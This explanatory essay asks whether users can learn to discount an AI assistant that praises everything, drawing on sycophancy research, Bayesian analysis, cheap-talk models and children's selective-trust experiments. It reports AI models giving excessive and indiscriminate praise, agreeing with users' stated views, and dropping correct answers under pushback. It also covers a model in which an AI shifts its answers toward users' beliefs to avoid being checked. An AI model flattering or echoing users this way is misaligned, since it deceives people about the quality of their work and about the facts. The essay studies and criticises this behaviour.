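# Can users learn to discount an AI that praises everything?

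## What it means to discount an AI's praise

A job applicant shows an AI assistant five versions of a cover letter, and the assistant calls all five excellent. Some of them may be, but the applicant can't learn which, because the assistant would have called a weak letter excellent too. Praise given to good and bad work alike is *indiscriminate praise*. The *informativeness* of praise is how much hearing it should change a listener's estimate of the work's quality, and indiscriminate praise has none. *Selective praise* goes mostly to good work, so it is somewhat informative.

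An applicant who spots the pattern can respond by *discounting*, which means giving a source's statements less weight because of what one knows about the source. Evidence on whether people do this with AI systems comes partly from psychology studies that predate chatbots, which examined how children and adults judge informants and advisors, and partly from recent experiments in which people talk to assistants that flatter them. The standard for judging the results is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the source is. Distrusting everything the assistant says would also fail that standard, since the applicant might do well to ignore its compliments but still accept its grammar corrections.

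### Forms of sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. Confirming a correct sum is not sycophantic, because the agreement is warranted. In ordinary speech, the word implies that the flatterer wants something. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy in AI to training data and optimization objectives instead of self-interest, and most researchers use the term for a pattern in a model's outputs.

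The term covers at least four behaviors. One is praise of the user's work, the subject of *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts only statements that evaluate the user or something the user has done, so "I understand why you feel that way" counts as sympathy, not praise. In one test, a user introduced as a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

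Agreeing with a user's opinion is different from praise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark in which users state a view before asking a question. The model agreed with the stated view 71.7 percent of the time, and 54.8 percent of the time when it was instructed to put accuracy first.

A model can also approve of what the user has done to other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models endorse users' actions more often than humans do. It also points out that flattering a user can require disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the flattering reply is that they did nothing wrong.

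Finally, a model may give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Naveed and Fain tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common errors, and had a simulated user push repeatedly for a different answer. GPT-5.4-mini was 59.6 percent accurate without special instructions, 81.9 percent with the accuracy instruction, and 8.7 percent when told to put agreement first.

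Writers often cite an experiment on one of these behaviors as evidence about another, which is unreliable because the behaviors can vary separately. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks meant to measure sycophancy. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on the benchmark that tests whether models drop factual answers when users object, but as the least sycophantic on the one that tests how models validate users who ask for personal advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that models encode sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise along distinct directions in their internal activity, and that adjusting one does not change the other.

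Researchers have studied praise less than agreement. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 examined models that openly endorse a user's factual or logical error, and only 12 examined open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Yet the 106 experts they surveyed rated unwarranted praise as clearly sycophantic, while they disagreed about subtler behaviors such as a deferential tone. Much of the evidence on how people respond to a flattering AI therefore concerns opinions and quarrels. It applies only indirectly to the applicant with five cover letters, who eventually gets an interview or no reply, whereas an opinion about the four-day week may never be tested that way.

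Experiments also differ in their comparison group. Some compare a flattering AI with one that challenges the user, which leaves unclear whether people are drawn to the flattery or put off by the challenge. For this reason, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares the flattering AI with a neutral assistant, and adds a challenging one in two of its studies.

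### Noticing, believing, acting, switching

The evidence on discounting makes more sense when the process is broken into four steps. First, the applicant may notice that the assistant flatters. Second, they may believe the praise less, so that "excellent" no longer raises their estimate of the letter. Third, they may act on the praise less, for instance by revising a letter that the assistant has approved. Fourth, they may switch advisors and show the next letter to a friend who hires people. Only the second step, the change in belief, is discounting in the strict sense. *Reliance* means how far people act on or adopt advice, as distinct from what they say about the advisor.

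Each step needs its own measurement. Researchers can measure noticing by asking people to rate how sycophantic a conversation was, and belief by comparing the grades people give the work before and after hearing the praise. Measuring reliance requires observing what people do next, and measuring switching requires giving them a second source to turn to.

A person can recognize flattery from an AI without discounting it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer lifted people's mood and their ratings of the computer even though they knew it was insincere. Their explanation is that people process compliments quickly, through feeling and rules of thumb, and do not always do the slower work of checking whether a compliment is deserved. People may also notice flattery without disapproving of it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic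 a conversation seems, separates several facets of that impression. Excitement, one of these facets, is associated with favorable views of the AI, while obsequiousness is not.

The later steps can also happen independently of each other. An applicant with a deadline in ten minutes may disbelieve the praise and send the letter anyway. Another may dismiss the compliments entirely but keep using the assistant because it is quick and free. Someone else may revise a praised letter only because a teacher demanded a second draft, without changing their view of the assistant.

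In Naveed and Fain's user studies, differences in how people rated an assistant did not come with detectable differences in what they did with its advice. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same assistant. In the other, 198 people got feedback from one of the four on emails they had written. In the discussions, people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. The four groups did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or, in the writing study, in the quality of the final emails. With about 50 people per group, the studies could have missed a modest difference, so they are weak evidence that the versions had equal effects. They are better evidence that rating an assistant is no substitute for measuring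 what people do with its advice.

### Two experimental designs

Developmental psychologists use the term *selective trust* for a preference for learning from informants who have proved accurate. In a typical study, a child of three or four watches two people name familiar objects. One names a ball and a cup correctly, and the other calls the ball a shoe. The child already knows these words and can tell without help who is wrong. The experimenter then produces an object the child has never seen. Sometimes the child chooses which person to ask about it, which measures switching. Sometimes each person offers a different name and the child says what the object is called, which comes closer to measuring belief. To study praise, an experimenter can have the informants judge good and bad drawings instead, with one informant praising them all.

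Studies with adults more often use a *judge-advisor task*. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and may then revise. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which equals (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). Suppose a judge thinks an essay deserves 60 points, hears 90 from the advisor, and settles on 70. The weight is 10 ÷ 30, or one third. It would be zero if the judge ignored the advice and one if the judge adopted it. Over many rounds, the experimenter can vary the advisor's accuracy and can supply or withhold *ground-truth feedback*, in which a source other than the advisor tells the judge the correct answer. If the advisor repeats the judge's own answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so researchers studying sycophancy have to record something else, such as how confident the judge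 becomes.

### Why assistants flatter

The question still matters because developers have not trained assistants to stop praising everything. Part of the reason is how they train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training pushes the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7 percent of experts agreed that this kind of preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy.

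Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism mathematically. For questions in which the user holds a false belief, when the training pressure β is small, the rate of agreement changes by approximately β × Cov(agreement, reward). The covariance is calculated over the answers the model would have given before this stage of training, and it is positive if agreeing answers tend to earn more reward. If every answer either agrees or corrects, agreement increases when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the initial share of agreeing answers, so training has little agreement to amplify in a model that almost always corrects the user.

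How much people prefer agreement is less settled than the experts' near-consensus suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preference judgments. In the collection with the strongest lean toward agreement, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, with ties in the rest. In the collection with the weakest lean, the gap was 1.5 percentage points. The lean was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, the researchers did not train a model on these judgments, and Shapira and colleagues' result explains how optimization could enlarge even a slight bias.

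Sycophancy can come from AI graders as well as human raters. Developers can have another AI model do the grading, and when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write a grading scheme for "supportiveness", the scheme rewarded answers that "validate their views". They trained versions of a small model with schemes for 20 values, picked because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of tests, compared with 36.93 percent when the schemes favored the opposite values. The effect was small but in the same direction for all 20 values.

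The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal helped weaken the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

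Later models are still sycophantic, to very different degrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Adding a short profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with memory might, raised the rate in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. It is not clear that the tendency is declining. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, nearly half of the quirks had all but vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

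The best measurement of praise in particular comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who compare the praise in a reply with the praise warranted given the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of them. They count anything above the warranted amount as excessive. By this measure, 12.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained excessive praise, as did 32.3 percent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, the highest rate among four models. Excessive praise was rare in chemistry and economics questions, where an answer is right or wrong, and common in moral reasoning, where the rate reached 41.9 percent for Claude and 67.7 percent for DeepSeek. Cover letters probably resemble the moral questions more than the chemistry ones. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate in all four models, including from 20.4 to 37.7 percent in Qwen3 30B.

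An assistant can exaggerate every time and still praise better work more highly. If it always calls fair work good and good work superb, a listener who knows its scale can still rank the work. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore also checked how far praise rises with merit. They sorted the exchanges into tenths by the amount of praise warranted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest tenth to 8.12 in the highest, while the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. How steeply the warranted amount rises depends on a curve they fitted to their own judgments of what is excessive, but the praise given is a tally of compliments weighted by strength, and it rose about fourfold. GPT-5.4 therefore gave more praise when more was warranted, but the increase was much smaller than the warranted one. Because the warranted amount depends on the user's expected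 ability as well as on the work, these figures don't show how the praise would vary across five letters by the same applicant.

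## How a listener can tell informative praise from empty praise

Suppose the applicant thinks a new cover letter is as likely to be good as bad, and the assistant then calls it excellent. How far this should change the applicant's mind depends on how often the assistant praises good letters compared with bad ones. The *likelihood ratio* of praise is the chance of hearing it if the work is good, divided by the chance of hearing it if the work is bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

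odds after praise = odds before praise × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the letter is good divided by the chance that it is bad. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

If an assistant praises 80 percent of good letters and 20 percent of bad ones, it is four times as likely to praise a good letter as a bad one. Its praise raises a listener's estimate that a letter is good from 50 percent to 80 percent. If it praises every letter, or 60 percent of letters at random, it is equally likely to praise good and bad letters, so its praise leaves the estimate at 50 percent.

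Nearly indiscriminate praise is almost as empty. If an assistant praises 98 percent of good letters and 90 percent of bad ones, the ratio is 98 ÷ 90, or about 1.09. Its praise then raises the estimated chance that a letter is good from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. A lack of praise is more informative. The assistant withholds praise from 2 percent of good letters and 10 percent of bad ones, a ratio of one fifth, so the estimate for an unpraised letter falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. But if half the letters are good, only about 6 in 100 will go unpraised.

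A listener can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong answer by assuming the wrong likelihood ratio. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an AI that picks examples to fit the user's existing hypothesis. A user who takes those examples for a fair sample of the world grows more confident with each one, even without wishful thinking. Praise can mislead in the same way. Suppose the applicant starts at even odds and assumes a ratio of 4, and the assistant compliments the letter's opening, structure and tone. If the applicant treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98 percent. If the assistant compliments everything, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

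### Learning the ratio from a record

Users have to estimate an assistant's praise rates from what it has praised before. The following example has three good pieces of work and three bad ones, a design borrowed from an experiment in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018). The listener can see for themselves which pieces are good.

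Let g be the praiser's rate of praising good work and b the rate for bad work. Before seeing any evidence, the listener treats every value of g from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), and does the same for b. If the praiser then praises all three good pieces, which has probability g³, the listener weights each possible value of g by g³. The weighted average of g is the integral of g⁴ divided by the integral of g³, both from 0 to 1, which is (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 4/5. If the praiser had praised none of the three, the weights would be (1 − g)³ and the average 1/5. In general, after k praises for n pieces, the estimated rate is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The same formula estimates b from the bad pieces.

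These averages are also the chances that the praiser will praise the next good piece and the next bad piece, so dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the next praise. The table applies this ratio to a new piece that the listener cannot see and thinks is 50 percent likely to be good.

| Record over six pieces | Chance of praise if good | Chance of praise if bad | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after praise |
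|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised only the three good pieces | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4 | 80% |
| Praised all six | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 50% |
| Praised only the three bad pieces | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 20% |

The praiser in the last row has reversed standards, and praise from that source is bad news.

Most people probably assume that praise has something to do with merit, whereas uniform priors give a stranger's praise a ratio of 1 before any record exists. Suppose the listener starts out expecting praise for two thirds of good work and one third of bad work, and a few observations can change this expectation. (Formally, the priors are Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2).) A stranger's praise then has a ratio of 2. After the praiser has praised all six pieces, the rates are 5/6 and 4/6, the ratio is 1.25, and new praise still raises a 50 percent estimate to 56 percent. After 20 good and 20 bad pieces, all praised, new praise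 raises the estimate only to 51 percent, so a trusting listener also learns to discount the praise but needs a longer record.

Praise for good pieces does little to expose a flatterer. When the praiser has praised three good pieces and the listener has seen no bad ones, the uniform priors give a ratio of (4/5) ÷ (1/2) = 1.6, so new praise raises the estimated chance that the new piece is good to 62 percent. That figure is the same whether the praiser is an honest critic or a flatterer. A single bad piece begins to separate them, because the figure falls to 55 percent if the praiser praises it and rises to 71 percent if not.

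Praise for bad work helps a listener spot a flatterer much more than praise for good work does. Consider two praisers with fixed habits: one praises 80 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work, while the flatterer praises 98 percent of good work and 90 percent of bad work. The flatterer is 1.8 times as likely to praise three good pieces in a row, which is weak evidence of flattery. It is about 91 times as likely to praise three bad pieces in a row (0.9³ ÷ 0.2³).

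This works only if the listener can judge the pieces without the praiser's help. If an assistant praises six cover letters of unknown quality, the letters may all be good and the assistant honest, or the letters may vary in quality and the assistant may be flattering the applicant. An applicant who takes the praise as proof that the letters are good can't then count them as evidence that the praise is accurate. Asaba and colleagues used tracings of shapes in their study partly because even a young child can see whether a line follows its template. Cover letters are harder to judge, and the people who most want feedback on them are often the least able to judge them. An applicant could still test whether the assistant praises a letter they know is bad, such as one with every mention of relevant experience deleted.

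A model's praise may be reliable for one kind of work but not for another. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that excessive praise was rare in economics and common in moral reasoning, so a user who had tested a model only on economics could give far too much weight to its praise for an ethical argument.

### Why frequency is a weaker clue

To tell whether praise is informative, a listener needs to track covariation, meaning whether praise becomes more common as quality improves. How often someone praises is not enough. The praisers in the first and last rows of the table each praised three pieces out of six, but their next praise moves the estimate in opposite directions. Someone who praised three pieces by tossing a coin would praise just as often and would tell the listener nothing about quality.

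How often an assistant praises work limits how much its praise can tell a listener. Suppose that 50 of 100 letters are good and the assistant praises 94. The chance that a praised letter is good is then at most 50 ÷ 94, or 53 percent. Vennemeyer and colleagues found some praise in 68.4 percent of GPT-5.4's replies and 88.2 percent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, though they counted remarks as mild as "That's correct". If half of the work were good, the presence of praise alone would indicate at most a 73 percent chance of good work for GPT-5.4 and 57 percent for DeepSeek. The limit also depends on the share of good work. If all 100 letters were good, an assistant with sound standards could praise every one.

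A model that praises users less often does not necessarily give less excessive praise. In the same measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users in 74.1 percent of replies, more often than GPT-5.4, but its rate of excessive praise was about 3 percentage points lower.

### Decoding exaggerated praise

An assistant that always praises may still vary how strongly it does so, and each word of praise then has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose an assistant calls every letter either "good" or "superb". It uses "superb" for 60 percent of good letters and 15 percent of bad ones, a ratio of 4, so "superb" raises a listener's estimate that the letter is good from 50 percent to 80 percent. It uses "good" for the other 40 percent of good letters and 85 percent of bad ones, a ratio of about 0.47, so "good" lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 32 percent. A listener who knows this assistant's habits should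 treat "good" as evidence that the letter is bad.

With numerical grades, the listener can subtract the usual inflation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) contains a model of this kind, in which the AI's message equals the truth, plus random error, plus a push in the direction the user leans. The user doesn't know the exact size of the push but knows its average. Applied to grades, with bell-shaped uncertainty throughout, the rule is:

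new estimate = old estimate + w × (grade − average inflation − old estimate)

The weight w is the variance of the user's uncertainty divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the AI's errors and the variance of the inflation. Suppose the applicant expects 60 points, the assistant gives 90, and its grades run 15 points too high on average. The applicant's uncertainty and the assistant's errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the inflation is always exactly 15 points, w is one half and the new estimate is 67.5. If the inflation also varies with a standard deviation of 10, w drops to one third and the new estimate is 65. The applicant can subtract the average inflation, but the grade is still less useful when the inflation varies. An applicant who ignored the inflation would end up at 75. Similarly, in the paper's model, a user who underestimates the push takes the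 surplus as real evidence for what they already believed.

To judge what a compliment means, a listener needs to know how readily the speaker gives them. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted compliments and found that DeepSeek averaged 1.29 for the tenth of exchanges that warranted the least praise and 3.06 for the tenth that warranted the most, both well above GPT-5.4's averages. The same amount of praise therefore means less from DeepSeek than from GPT-5.4. How readily a model gives praise can also depend on the listener. On reasoning problems, Claude praised 67.7 percent of the users whose background suggested the lowest ability and about 51 percent of those whose background suggested the highest. Someone who learns a model's habits by watching a colleague's conversations may therefore misread the praise in their own.

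### Weighing kindness against information

People already make adjustments like these for one another. A friend who says that a dull talk was "fine" may be trying to spare the speaker's feelings, and the speaker may allow for that. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Talking with tact*, built a mathematical model of such exchanges. The model's speaker wants to inform and also wants to be kind, and chooses words by their total value:

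value of a word = (weight on informing × how well the word conveys the truth) + (weight on kindness × how good the word makes the work sound)

The model measures how well a word conveys the truth by the logarithm of the probability that a literal-minded listener would give to the truth after hearing it. The speaker usually, but not always, picks the word with the higher value. The real listener knows this and reasons backward from the word to the quality of the work and the speaker's weights.

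A simplified version with two words shows how kindness lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a literal-minded listener who hears "great" becomes 90 percent sure that the letter is good, and one who hears "weak" becomes 90 percent sure that it is bad. The wish to inform then favors the true word by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. The speaker says "great" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is the total advantage of "great" over "weak". A speaker with no wish to be kind says "great" about 90 percent of the time for good letters and 10 percent for bad ones, a ratio of 9. Now suppose kindness adds 2.2 in favor of "great" regardless of the letter's quality. For a bad letter the two motives cancel, and the speaker says "great" half the time. For a good letter they add up, and the speaker says it 98.8 percent of the time. The ratio falls to about 2, so "great" raises a 50 percent estimate that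 the letter is good to only 66 percent, instead of 90. If the speaker cares only about kindness, the letter's quality doesn't affect the choice and the ratio is 1. But criticism from a kind speaker is more informative. "Weak" lowers the same 50 percent estimate to about 2 percent, compared with 10 percent when the speaker has no wish to be kind.

Yoon and colleagues tested their full model, which has five words from "terrible" to "amazing", on short stories. In a typical story, Ann bakes a cake and asks Bob about it. Thirty people first judged which words fitted which ratings on a five-heart scale, to establish the literal meanings. Another 35 read what Bob said and whether he wanted to be honest, nice or mean, then estimated how many hearts he privately gave the cake. They inferred a lower rating from a nice Bob's compliments than from an honest Bob's. The model predicts a larger gap for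 stronger words, so listeners should discount a nice Bob's "amazing" more than his "okay". Readers took "bad" equally seriously from a nice Bob and an honest one, though the bottom of the scale may have left no room for a difference. The model accounted for 97 percent of the variation in average answers in the honest and nice conditions. It did worse when a mean Bob called the cake amazing, because readers heard sarcasm, which the model doesn't include.

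In that experiment, the readers knew Bob's motive. People using an AI assistant usually have to infer the motive, and a final group of 45 people did something closer to this by judging Bob's goals from his words and his private rating. They rated him as most honest when his word matched his rating, and as nicer the more positive the word was. So when people can see that praise is undeserved, they attribute it to kindness, and a listener needs to make that inference to discount the next compliment. But the participants read stories about other people's cakes, so the study doesn't show that people are as objective about praise for their own work.

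*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the model that adds the wish to *appear* both kind and honest. This helps explain why people who want to be both call a terrible cake "not amazing", which spares feelings and still conveys some information. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted this version to the word choices of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the fitted weights on these goals in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals shifted people's. A developer can put such an instruction where users don't see it. An assistant's likelihood ratio may therefore change suddenly, and the user's record of its past praise would still reflect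 the old ratio.

### When the speaker has something to gain

The polite speaker still cares somewhat about the truth. Economists have studied speakers who may not care about it at all, under the name *cheap talk*, which means messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that every such situation has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's words don't depend on the facts and the listener ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing alone, because the listener loses nothing by ignoring words that never vary with the facts, and the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully for someone who isn't listening. If the speaker always wants the same response, such as a satisfied user, then in the simplest case no informative outcome is stable. If "excellent" reliably pleased users, the speaker would say it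 about everything, and users would learn nothing from it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased speaker who shares some of the listener's interests can convey partial information, in effect reporting only which range the truth falls in. Suppose letters are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the speaker wants the applicant's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. A stable language then has two words, "weak" and "good", with the boundary at 0.3. An applicant who hears "weak" estimates 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "good" estimates 0.65, the middle of the upper range. For a letter worth exactly 0.3, the speaker would like the estimate to be 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the speaker has no reason to move the boundary. With two words, the boundary lies at 0.5 minus twice the bias. A bias of 0.05 makes three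 words possible. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the lower range vanishes and the speaker's words carry no information.

A speaker who only wants to please may still be believable when comparing things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an assistant that flatters every letter might still rank two of them honestly, provided the user has not revealed a favorite. Wolitzky cautions that this honesty may be fragile, since even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

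This analysis assumes a speaker who chooses words for their effect, but a language model may praise everything just because training made praise its default. The conclusion for the listener is the same, because praise that doesn't vary with quality has a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever its cause.

Incentives can also make a speaker echo the listener. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge workers by their supervisors' opinions. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and a worker can find a better one through effort. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. A worker who doesn't know that estimate does best by studying the problem and reporting honestly. But a worker who has heard that the boss thinks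 the number is 80 does better by shifting an honest estimate of 50 toward 80, and one who is certain of the boss's estimate can report 80 without studying the problem at all. The boss then hears agreement whether or not 80 is right. Human raters who score an AI's answers during training are in the boss's position whenever they can't check the answers themselves.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so workers need not echo their boss. *Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men make their views known. Users of AI assistants often reveal their views too, as when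 an applicant writes "I think this is my best letter yet" above the text.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows how an AI can similarly come to echo users' beliefs without any reward for agreement. In its model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks in its advertising. If users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, moving answers away from what users expect, because a better-informed AI would give bolder answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy moves at least some answers toward what users already believe, because a small move in that direction lowers the risk of a check enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. In one illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero for a wholly expected answer to about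 a quarter for a very surprising one, and the company shifts about 85 percent of the AI's assessments toward the user's view. This result is theoretical and assumes that the company can anticipate how users check.

An applicant who thinks their application letter is good expects an AI assistant to praise it and is surprised by criticism. If applicants double-check only the criticism, they give the assistant's developer a reason to make it flatter them. They also never find the bad letters that the assistant praised, which are the best evidence that its praise is unreliable.

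## How children learn whose praise to believe

To judge how informative someone's praise is, a listener needs to know how that person has responded to work the listener can tell is bad. Asaba and colleagues gave preschool children this information and tested whether the children used it when the praise was for their own work.

### The tracing experiment

Forty children aged four and five each traced two shapes, and the experimenter hid the tracings in envelopes. The children then watched two videos in which a boy called Johnny asks a teacher which of his six tracings are good. Three of the tracings follow the template closely and three clearly don't. One teacher says "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other says it only about the three good ones, and says "Hm, this one's okay!" about the rest in an equally friendly tone.

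The experimenter then took the child's envelopes out of the room and brought them back with a sticker on each. The experimenter explained that one teacher from the videos had called the first tracing great and the other teacher had called the second one great. The child had to pick the better tracing to show to their own teacher. Both tracings had received the same praise, so the only reason to prefer one was how the two teachers had judged Johnny's work.

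The children chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher 72.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 40 children, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 85 percent. When 86 adults chose which of another child's tracings to enter in a contest, they picked the selectively praised one 87.2 percent of the time.

The selective teacher also gave less praise, so the children might have trusted the person who was harder to impress. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the three bad tracings, so that both teachers praised equally often. Of 24 four-year-olds, 75 percent still chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher, as did 90.1 percent of 91 adults.

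So children of this age can tell which of two people gives more informative praise. We don't know how much they discount the less informative praise, because they never said how good they thought either tracing was. They may also have just counted each teacher's mistakes, which is simpler than comparing praise rates. The teacher who praised everything was wrong about three tracings, the reversed teacher was wrong about all six, and the selective teacher was never wrong. Counting mistakes would fail with a strict teacher who praises only the very best work, because that teacher may misjudge as many pieces as a flatterer does, even though the strict teacher's praise is much better evidence of quality.

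The task was also easier than judging a real flatterer. The children saw all six verdicts within minutes, on tracings whose quality was obvious, and the researchers left out the few children who couldn't remember which tracings each teacher had praised. An applicant sees an AI assistant's praise over weeks, mixed in with other requests.

### Seeing praise as kindness

Adults in the tracing experiment attributed undeserved praise to kindness, with 93 percent picking the teacher who praised everything as the one who "was trying to be nice". In an earlier draft of the paper, Asaba and colleagues reported that children were split almost evenly on this question, but those children had just chosen a tracing, which may have influenced their answer. For the published version, the researchers asked a separate group of 40 children who had not chosen a tracing, and 82.5 percent picked the teacher who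 praised everything.

Four- and five-year-olds can therefore recognize that indiscriminate praise is meant kindly. That may not be why they discount it, because the children who gave clear answers about niceness were not the ones who chose between tracings. Adults don't judge niceness only by how much someone praises. When both teachers praised three tracings, 72.5 percent of adults thought the one who praised the bad tracings was trying to be nice.

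### When children can't check the work

The experiment extends earlier research on selective trust. In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) found that children preferred to learn new words from people who had named familiar objects correctly. In both studies, children could check for themselves whether someone was right.

Without such a check, children often side with whoever is nicer, and Asaba and colleagues cite three studies that show this. Lane, Wellman and Gelman (2013) found that preschoolers assume nice people are knowledgeable and believe what they say, even about things those people had no chance to see. In a study by Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013), children trusted a nice non-expert over a mean expert on questions in the expert's field. Boseovski, Marble and Hughes (2017) found that even school-aged children tend to judge positive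 assessments of someone's music or drawings as more accurate than negative ones. Asaba and colleagues suggest that children in these studies relied on niceness because they had no way to judge for themselves whether the speaker was right.

In a more recent experiment, *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 169 kindergarten children a cartoon about a boy called Lele, who completes four activities such as building with blocks. One teacher praises him and gives him a reward each time. The other just states what he has done, as in "Lele, you have finished building." The children then saw unfamiliar objects and chose which teacher to ask for the name. They also heard each teacher give a different name and chose which to believe. Both times they chose the teacher who gave praise and rewards more often than chance would predict, although nothing in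 the cartoon suggested that this teacher knew more words.

Praising a failure could have exposed the generous teacher as a flatterer, but the children never saw this happen because Lele finished everything he started. The effect of the praise itself is also unclear because, in the first experiment, it always came with a gift. A second experiment tested praise and gifts separately but had no neutral teacher for comparison.

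The contrast with the tracing experiment only loosely supports Asaba and colleagues' explanation, because the studies differ in the children's ages and in what they had to decide, as well as in whether they could check the work. A stronger test would show Johnny's tracings to some children and hide them from others, while keeping the teachers' words the same. If the explanation is right, people would find indiscriminate praise most persuasive when they can't judge their own work.

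### Learning from a single teacher

Every child in the tracing experiment saw both teachers before choosing. Most people who use an AI assistant don't get to make that comparison, and a study of a different teaching fault suggests this could matter. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba tested whether children notice when a teacher tells the truth but leaves things out.

Children first watched an adult discover everything a toy could do. A puppet teacher then showed one of the toy's functions to Elmo, a puppet who had never seen the toy. This was a complete lesson for one toy, which had only one function, but the other toy had four, so its teacher had left out three. The children rated how helpful each teacher had been from 0 to 20, and the researchers varied which teacher came first.

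| Age | Teacher seen first | Average rating of complete teacher | Average rating of incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 4–5 | Complete | 17.0 | 10.9 |
| 4–5 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 15.4 |

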